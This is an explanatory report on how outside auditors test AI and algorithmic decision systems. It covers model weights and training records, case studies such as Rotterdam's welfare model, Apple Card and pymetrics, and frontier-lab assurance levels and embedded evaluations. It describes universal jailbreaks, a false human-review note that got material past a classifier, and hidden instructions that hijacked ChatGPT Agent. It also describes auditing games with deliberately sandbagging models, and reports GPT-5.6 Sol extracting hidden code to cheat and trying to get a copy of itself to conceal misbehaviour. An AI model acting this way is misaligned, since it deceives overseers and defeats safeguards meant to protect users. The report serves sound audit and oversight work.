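Asking the model to explain its decisions worked best when the explanation was true. When the explanation gave a false rule, an auditor who used it did slightly worse than one who had only the decisions. The gradient-based method was nearly as good in all three cases, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know whether the explanation is true.

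Gradients were even more useful for finding out which facts mattered, which is what the lender's auditor needs to know about postcode. For models not trained to explain themselves, a score for naming the right facts rose from about 62 to 78 out of 100. Other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, barely improved the predictions. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools mostly reflected which fact was being examined, such as colour, and not whether the rule used it.

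In small simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that gradients gave an advantage of about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions, except where the model explained itself truthfully. The advantage shrank as the auditor saw more decisions. They also found that extra queries could help more than access to the internals. Access to the weights is therefore most useful when an auditor can send few queries.

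### Government tests of real safeguards

In 2025, AISI and its American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic for flaws that nobody had planted. The companies gave them access that customers don't have.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests.

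According to OpenAI, some of these failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find without such access. An ordinary attacker has to experiment blindly and may lose their account before finding anything. By the end of the intensive testing, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI expected its monitoring to catch anyone who tried. AISI's success shows that the safeguards had flaws, but not how easily a real attacker could exploit them.

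*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes similar access to Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to versions with more protection. They also saw the classifier's score for each attempt, so they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to success. They found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifier. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of only blocking that one attack.

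CAISI's best-known finding depended less on special access. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. It combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, which let it take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system, but CAISI tested the released product, so a skilled outsider might have found the same flaws.

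These reports come from the companies, which chose what to publish. Neither describes a comparison with equally skilled testers who had only ordinary user accounts. They explain how deeper access can speed up a search but don't show how many more flaws it reveals.

### Would the results hold with a dishonest owner?

These experiments involve few human teams and artificial flaws, and their organisers may want the research to succeed. The numbers are too small for precise estimates. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial game, and say they can't estimate detection rates. AuditBench involved thousands of investigations, but its main results come from one kind of agent and one original model.

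Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal workings, while a flaw that develops naturally may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage in these games carries over to natural behaviour. Sometimes the planting doesn't work well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. Its fine-tuning method worked on all seven. An auditor who missed the behaviour in one of the other six might have had little to find.

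Sandbagging may be different. AISI's red team trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it, and Taylor and colleagues think this may have made them harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident. But the training may also have made the lost performance easier to restore.

The organisers of these tests cooperated with the auditors, which matters most when applying the results to an owner who may be dishonest. AISI's red team built models to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, but it handed over the real weights, and the rules forbade it to train the models against white-box methods. Anthropic's agents likewise searched genuine training data. An owner who deleted the Oxford documents would have removed the quickest way to find the answer. An auditor with the real weights could still have found traces of those documents in the model's activations, so access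 to the weights can partly make up for missing records.

The failures in these tests are stronger evidence than the success rates. AISI's auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours, and still recommended deploying a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A real owner who wanted to deceive them could have made the task harder. Access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that auditors will find a deliberately hidden flaw.

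The evidence that auditors benefit from being allowed to train the model also holds up fairly well against the objections. Training on one example recovered abilities in Cedar that prompts had missed, and Che and colleagues found the same pattern across their 65 models. A dishonest owner might build a model that resists such training, but an auditor's attempt to train it would not help the owner.

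It is much less clear whether black-box or white-box tools work better, since the ranking changed with the flaw, how researchers planted it and the agent's skill. An auditor who has the weights can also use black-box tools, so the strong results for those tools are not a reason to withhold the weights. Extra tools can distract auditors, but auditors can test them first and discard those that fail. AISI's team, for example, told the model Oak to sandbag, saw that a probe's deception score didn't rise, and stopped using that probe.

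## What do training data, code and documents add, and how can they be verified?

An auditor with the lender's weights can measure how much postcode affects a decision, but can't find out why the lender put postcode in the model. For that, the auditor needs outside-the-box access to the lender's training data, source code, test results, messages and staff. This access can also help the auditor find problems faster. In Anthropic's auditing game, for example, searching the training data was a quicker way to find the hidden objective than examining the model's internals.

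### Questions that only the records can answer

Suppose the lender's experiment log shows that version 11 of its model, which did not use postcode, predicted repayment correctly for 81.2% of test applicants. Version 12 added postcode and scored 81.4%. An analyst then warned a manager that version 12 would approve 50% of group B, compared with 55% under version 11, and the manager chose version 12 anyway.

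An auditor could learn from queries and weights what postcode does in version 12, but not that the lender had an almost equally accurate alternative, or that the manager knew how the change would harm group B. Both facts can matter in court. Cen and Alur point out that intent is a factor in culpability under much of US law. In US employment law, it also matters whether a less discriminatory method would have met the same business need. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had data on millions of decisions by hiring models, but they could not tell whether such a method existed because they had not seen how the vendor developed the models.

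Records can also show where the labels came from. A label is the answer a model learns to predict, such as whether a past borrower defaulted. Suppose 10% of borrowers in every district missed a payment, but the lender's staff recorded all the missed payments as defaults in some districts and only half of them in others. The default rates in the training data would be 10% and 5%, and the model would learn that some districts are twice as risky as others. Testing the model against the lender's records would not expose the mistake, because those records contain the same bias.

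Companies sometimes learn of problems through their own tests. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned this only from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed Facebook to justify the formula or drop it. Casper and colleagues add that auditors who know what a company has already tested can focus on what it hasn't tested.

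Code and deployment records can also reveal other models, such as a separate program that screens applicants first.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for material on systems like this. Only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the chart file also contained the underlying rows of real data, which the city had left in by mistake.

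To measure the effect of gender, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a score in the range that led to an investigation. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to get such a score.

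The method also separated the effect of being a parent from the effects of correlated factors. In the original data, parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for parents with one child was 1.09, so most of the difference seems to have come from other inputs, such as relationship history.

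An auditor with only black-box access could have run these comparisons if it had known the model's 315 inputs and had realistic cases to submit. Other findings required the city's files. The list of inputs included caseworkers' subjective judgements, such as comments on people's appearance. The code included a script to test whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam says that similar internal tests later found bias it could not remove, so it suspended the model. Lighthouse Reports adds in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

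The training data also showed that young people were underrepresented. According to public statistics, people under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and the model learned from these few examples to give younger people higher scores.

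The way the city chose whom to investigate also skewed the dataset. It had investigated some people after anonymous tips, and others because they belonged to a group it had decided to look into. About half of the people in the dataset had broken the rules, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% of recipients the city had picked at random. If tips about women were more reliable than the city's other methods, the model could have learned to associate women with rule-breaking, even if men broke the rules just as often.

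The leaked rows did not include the labels, which recorded whether each person had broken the rules. Lighthouse Reports therefore could not tell whether the model was less accurate for some groups than for others, or whether groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days, but the increases did not show whether its model discriminated.

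The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), read several thousand pages of records, and interviewed witnesses and people who had complained. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the bank had not broken fair lending law.

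The applicants' files also helped explain the complaints. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit scores, for instance because only one of them had a mortgage in their name. Someone who saw only the two offers could not have known this. The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and checked the answers against the bank's credit policy, which applicants usually can't do themselves.

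The report says little about the analysis. US lenders are not allowed to consider an applicant's sex, and the report does not explain how the regulator identified which applicants were women. If it guessed from first names, mistakes would have made any gap between men and women look smaller. With equal numbers of each and 10% of each misclassified, a real gap of 10 points would look like 8.

The report also does not list the factors the regression held constant. A lender that penalises certain postcodes can appear to treat two groups equally if the analysis compares only people from the same postcode. Because the applicant data came from the bank, the finding also depends on that data being complete.

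### The source code of pymetrics

Pymetrics helped employers screen job applicants. Applicants played online games, and a model built for each job recommended those who played like the employer's best current staff. The company said it tested every model before use against the 80% rule for hiring, comparing each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a Northeastern University team checked this claim in summer 2020. The company gave the team its source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was blank, and the other seven came from work for real clients. One of those seven came with all its data.

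The auditors found that the code calculated the 80% rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also posed as a dishonest employer and submitted distorted data about its staff, but no biased model passed the test undetected. The software did not stop a data scientist from deploying a model without testing it, so pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist to prevent this. An outsider who could only query the finished model would not have learned about this gap or these safeguards.

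To stay independent, the auditors did not tell pymetrics what tests they planned, took their payment before delivering the results, and published their contract. In their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. At the company's request, however, they redacted a section on how it trained its models. Four of the later paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. The paper states that these four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

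The audit covered only the tests the company ran before a model went into use. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions, from December 2018 to December 2022. The table shows their results for applicants who stated their race. The last column gives the number of positions where a group's rate broke the 80% rule and chance was an unlikely explanation.

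| Group | Share recommended | Compared with white applicants | Positions that failed the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 91% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 90% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 97% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | – | 0.5% |

Every group passes the rule comfortably when all applications are pooled, because better results in some positions offset worse results in others. But about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the rule for that group.

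These figures don't show that the auditors made a mistake, because a model could pass pymetrics' own test and still fail in use. The company tested each model before use on past players from its database, with equal numbers from each group, and the people who applied for a particular job could be quite different. The audit confirmed that pymetrics ran the test it described, but not that the test predicted how real applicants would fare. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), published before the new figures, presented the audit as an example of accountable AI done well.

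### When the owner supplies the evidence

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed in good faith that pymetrics really used the code, documents and data it gave them. After their analysis, they watched one of the company's data scientists train and deploy a model, and the process matched the code they had read. This was a useful check, but the company had arranged the demonstration.

An owner can supply wrong data without intending to deceive anyone. Facebook gave data on how people interacted with posts and links to academic researchers, who used it for two years in many studies of misinformation. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged enough with political pages to make their leanings clear. Researchers who treated these users as typical could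 have badly misjudged what the less political half saw and shared.

Under New York City's law on hiring tools, auditors must use historical data from employers, and may use artificial test data only if there is too little historical data. Cen and Alur note that an audit may leave out certain periods if this is publicly disclosed. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, so the analysis by race or sex excludes applicants who didn't state theirs.

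The maker of a tool may pool data from several employers for the audit. To Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example seems to merge all of it. Under that method, the pymetrics models would pass with a ratio of 90% for Black applicants, and the public summary would omit the positions that failed. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to test each position separately.

A dishonest owner can also select records that make it look fair. If it approved *a* of *n* applicants from a group, it can show any higher approval rate *r* by leaving out some refusals:

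refusals to leave out = n − a / r

If the lender approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in group B, leaving out 167 refusals (1,000 − 500 / 0.6) would make its 50% approval rate look like 60%. The remaining records are all genuine, so replaying them through the committed model would reproduce every decision. If the lender chose the 167 at random from the group's refusals, the remaining refusals would look normal too. Analysis of the file alone could not then detect the omission, because a lender that really approved 60% could have produced the same file. A larger file would not help if the lender left out the same share of refusals. The auditor needs evidence from outside the file to find out which records are missing.

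### Samples and outside records

Auditors can start by choosing the sample themselves. In the pymetrics audit, the company randomly selected five of the notebooks. It could instead have given the auditors a numbered list of all its recent projects and let them choose. This would stop a company from picking its best work, but not from leaving a project off the list.

A list from someone else can expose such omissions. When people apply for credit, the lender often checks their history with a credit bureau, which keeps a record of the check. An auditor with legal access to these records could pick past applicants at random and ask the lender for their files. If the lender had 2,000 applicants and hid 167 of them, the chance that 35 randomly chosen applicants would all be in its file is

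(1 − 167 / 2,000)³⁵ ≈ 0.047

or less than 5%. The outside list has to include people the lender refused, however. Apple Card applications led to a "hard inquiry", the kind of check that can lower a credit score, only after the applicant had accepted an offer. A list of these inquiries would not have included anyone the bank refused.

Comparing totals takes less work. Lighthouse Reports needed only public statistics to discover how few young people were in Rotterdam's training data. It could not do the same for ethnic background, because the city refused to say how many of its welfare recipients had a migrant background. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that the flaw in Facebook's data for researchers came to light when Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University noticed that the data did not match the company's own "Widely Viewed Content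 Report". Comparing two of a company's own sources can catch an honest mistake, but a company that wanted to deceive would make them agree.

Correct totals also don't guarantee correct contents, so the auditor would have to compare individual records with payslips or tax returns to catch altered incomes.

### Repeating the work

An auditor with the lender's training data and code can retrain the model using the same settings and random numbers, then compare the result with the committed weights. A match is strong evidence that this data and code produced the model. If the lender had removed training records from the auditor's copy or used an undeclared input, the weights would almost certainly differ.

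The auditor can also train a version without postcode. If that version is almost as accurate, the lender can't credibly claim that it needed postcode, even if it has deleted every trace of version 11. But the experiment would not show that the manager knew at the time that postcode added little accuracy. Lighthouse Reports could not have repeated Rotterdam's training, because it did not have the labels.

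Repeating the training does not catch false or biased labels. If the lender's staff recorded defaults more strictly in some districts, an auditor who trains on the same labels will get the same biased model. To find the bias, the auditor would have to check those labels against the original payment records for a sample of borrowers.

### Do the weights fit the claimed data?

Retraining a large language model for every audit would cost too much. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes cheaper checks. The developer gives the auditor its data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint could have come from the data the developer claims to have used just before saving it.

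The main test works because a model briefly remembers what it has just trained on. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, so a lower loss is better. For each checkpoint and each text, the auditor calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

Suppose the average loss is 3.20 on unseen texts and 3.15 on the texts from the latest stretch of training. Memorisation is the difference, 0.05, and it should have been close to zero at the previous checkpoint. If memorisation doesn't jump between the two checkpoints, the developer may have invented a checkpoint or trained on other data.

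Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, saving 18 checkpoints as they trained it. The test detected fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones. It could also detect that a developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data for one stretch of training. Checking 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests used only 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

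A dishonest developer might construct a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer calculate a fingerprint of the whole dataset before training and use it to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document changes the fingerprint and therefore the whole order, so the order of a false dataset would not match what each checkpoint has memorized.

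Secret additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test for texts it doesn't know about. It can repeat one stretch of training on the declared data and see whether it arrives at roughly the same weights. In the experiment, this detected an extra 5% of computer code in a single stretch. But repeating a stretch is expensive, so the auditor can do it for only a few. If a developer had added secret data to 9 of the 18 stretches, three chosen at random would include at least one of these with probability

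1 − (9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16) ≈ 0.90

If the developer had added data to only one stretch, the chance would be 3 in 18, or about 17%. A large addition also causes an unusual jump in the weights, so the auditor knows where to look. A small addition may not, and the method therefore can't rule out that the developer added a few copyrighted books or the examples needed to plant a backdoor.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer cannot fix the data from those attempts in advance. This seriously limits its use on current language models, which usually go through a lot of such training. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a starting point that some attacks may still defeat.

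Their method also requires the developer to show the auditor its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by proving statements about the data and weights without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining AI and cryptography, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, such as the number of people under 27, and verify the answers. A similar system proves that a developer followed a fairness rule when training a decision tree. According to the survey, proofs of training are only beginning to reach the prototype stage. These proofs also can't show that the data is accurate, so a lender could prove that it trained its model correctly on false labels.

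All these checks require the auditor to know that the model exists. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests finding hidden models by logging snapshots of the weights during large training runs. The developer would have to produce training data and settings that account for each snapshot, so it could not easily keep a whole run secret. This works only if the developer can't turn off the logging or train on computers without it.

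### Interviewing staff separately

Staff may know things that no document mentions. The lender's auditor could ask each analyst separately who proposed using postcode, which other versions the team tried and where it saved the results. If an analyst mentions version 11, the auditor can ask for its files. If the lender says these no longer exist, the auditor can look for backups or retrain that version. The auditor could also investigate further where the analysts give different accounts of the same decision.

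In the Apple Card investigation, the regulator used interviews as well as records and data. Its report describes no interview that contradicted the bank's documents, so the case provides little evidence of how well interviews uncover deception.

Interviews can also reveal the auditor's plans. In their first meetings with pymetrics staff, Wilson and colleagues asked only general questions so that the company could not tell what they would test. If an auditor asks about postcode on the first day, the lender has time to prepare its answers and files.

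Employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, or may not know. If only the analyst and the manager knew about version 11 and neither mentions it, the auditor may never find out it existed.

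## How much access do auditors of frontier AI companies get, and what can they conclude?

Outside evaluators of the most advanced language models usually get far less than the weights, records and interviews discussed so far. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they often get days rather than weeks to test a model. Companies also tell evaluators little about the model, and evaluators often can't verify what they are told. In September 2026 frontier AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access, and OpenAI announced its first such arrangements in November.

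### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much confidence it deserves. Financial auditors offer either "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. The table shows what each level requires and what they expect an audit at that level to reveal. They describe the costs as loose estimates. The readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026 and depend on investment in new tools and procedures.

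| Level | Typical access | Duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with chain of thought and with safety filters on or off; written statements by the company | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
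| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs and data; safety documents; staff interviews | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; all relevant staff and safety-related messages | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several colluding parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
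| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, with several independent audit teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mainly catch mistakes. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on evidence it has gathered itself. For example, it reruns some of the company's safety tests to confirm the reported results and checks that the model it received is the one customers use. But it still assumes that the areas it samples are typical of the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, as a lender would be if it left 167 refusals out of a file.

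AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deception. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any part of the company, so the company can't steer the auditor towards its best-run departments. The auditor also checks how the company uses its computing power. If the company's chips ran for 100 million hours in a quarter, and its declared training runs and services account for 92 million of them, the auditor can ask what the other 8 million were for. This works only if the usage logs are genuine, so AAL-4 adds checks on the hardware.

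Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader, who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat, would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. They suggest AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

The "can detect" column contains expectations, not measured detection rates. For example, AAL-2 auditors are expected to use a model's internals to look for sandbagging, but in AISI's auditing game a team with the full weights misjudged three of the five models even after it could train them. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies and would probably get more work if the companies adopted the scale.

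The level of assurance matters most when a conclusion is favourable, because even a short audit can find a single serious failure that shows a safeguard doesn't work. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU's code

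The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It doesn't define "appropriate", but says it may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* interprets these as three rising levels of access.

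| Access level | Model access | Information | Term in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

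These levels describe what the evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' levels describe how much confidence the conclusion deserves. An evaluator with AL3 access for two days would have little time to use it, so could not offer much assurance.

The levels of information apply to training data, deployment settings, safety measures and the company's own test results. With minimal information about test results, an evaluator gets only the company's assertions, perhaps just yes-or-no answers. With substantial information, it learns how the company ran each test, how large the sample was and how uncertain the result is. With comprehensive information, it can read the full reports and the transcripts of attempts to break the model. The transcripts could show, for instance, that a model scored badly on a dangerous task because the testers hardly tried to draw the ability out.

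The paper reports that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This check might have alerted METR to an obvious mistake, but it couldn't show whether OpenAI's own tests were any good.

The code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer period, though, the company may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases.

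The three levels are the paper's interpretation, not the EU's. According to the paper, the standards may change. On this reading, black-box access could be enough for a minor update, in which case the code would permit an evaluation that can't detect deliberate concealment.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an auditor can establish with access near the bottom of the scale. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without guard rails, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. This is roughly the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-1.

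METR tried to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

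| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR's highest estimate is more than 20 times its lowest, and it considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and would not allow a company to fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

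METR also had to rely on OpenAI for evidence of how the model behaved inside the company. OpenAI told METR about several incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI was catching and reporting faults like these, it would probably catch more dangerous ones too.

METR learned only of incidents that OpenAI had both noticed and chosen to share, which weakens that inference. METR also warns that a later model that shows far fewer faults may have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators can't rule this out with the usual pre-release tests, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

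### Promises of employee-like access

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors all internal use of it and how the company responds to warnings. Apollo therefore wants embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it had already been preparing to become an embedded assessor.

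In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these pledges as commitments to employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. They went much further than the six days METR had spent at OpenAI investigating the break-in. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the companies ignored their findings.

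On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the details summarised here.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
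| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; one public report |

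The four have different roles. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI than an outside assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which he takes as a sign of its motives. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

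These are substantial improvements on a week of queries, but they are not what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two seem able to talk to staff. None can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

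OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Having to ask still gives the company a say in whom assessors interview and lets it know which employees they want to question.

Staff may be reluctant to talk to an assessor. In October, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three former employees accused OpenAI of firing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious.

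Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He finds the claim about the accord plausible, but sees the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise. He also gives the company credit for choosing credible partners when it didn't have to choose any.

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the pilots fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's four months and METR's training records fit AAL-2, but that level also includes a broader look at company practices, with interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams. Even the access a real employee has might fall short of AAL-3, because most employees can't demand to see whatever system or record they like.

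### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment that the non-profit's staff will carry out at OpenAI's offices from early December 2026. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and to raw chains of thought. They will also be able to read selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents, in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. They can run some of their own tests too.

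Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. So OpenAI can still withhold a set of transcripts, but readers will learn that it did. This helps only with material that Transluce knows to ask for. If OpenAI has an unfavourable evaluation that appears in none of the documents, Transluce may never request it.

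OpenAI also has to approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace, but Transluce accepts no other payment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-3 and above to be paid by someone other than the company they audit, because an auditor who needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Transluce avoids that pressure, but it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI could withhold that access.

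If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives. The next step is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and provides independent oversight. If this route fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The public therefore won't learn about any problems Transluce finds in those models, but the committee, which is outside management, will get the complete findings.

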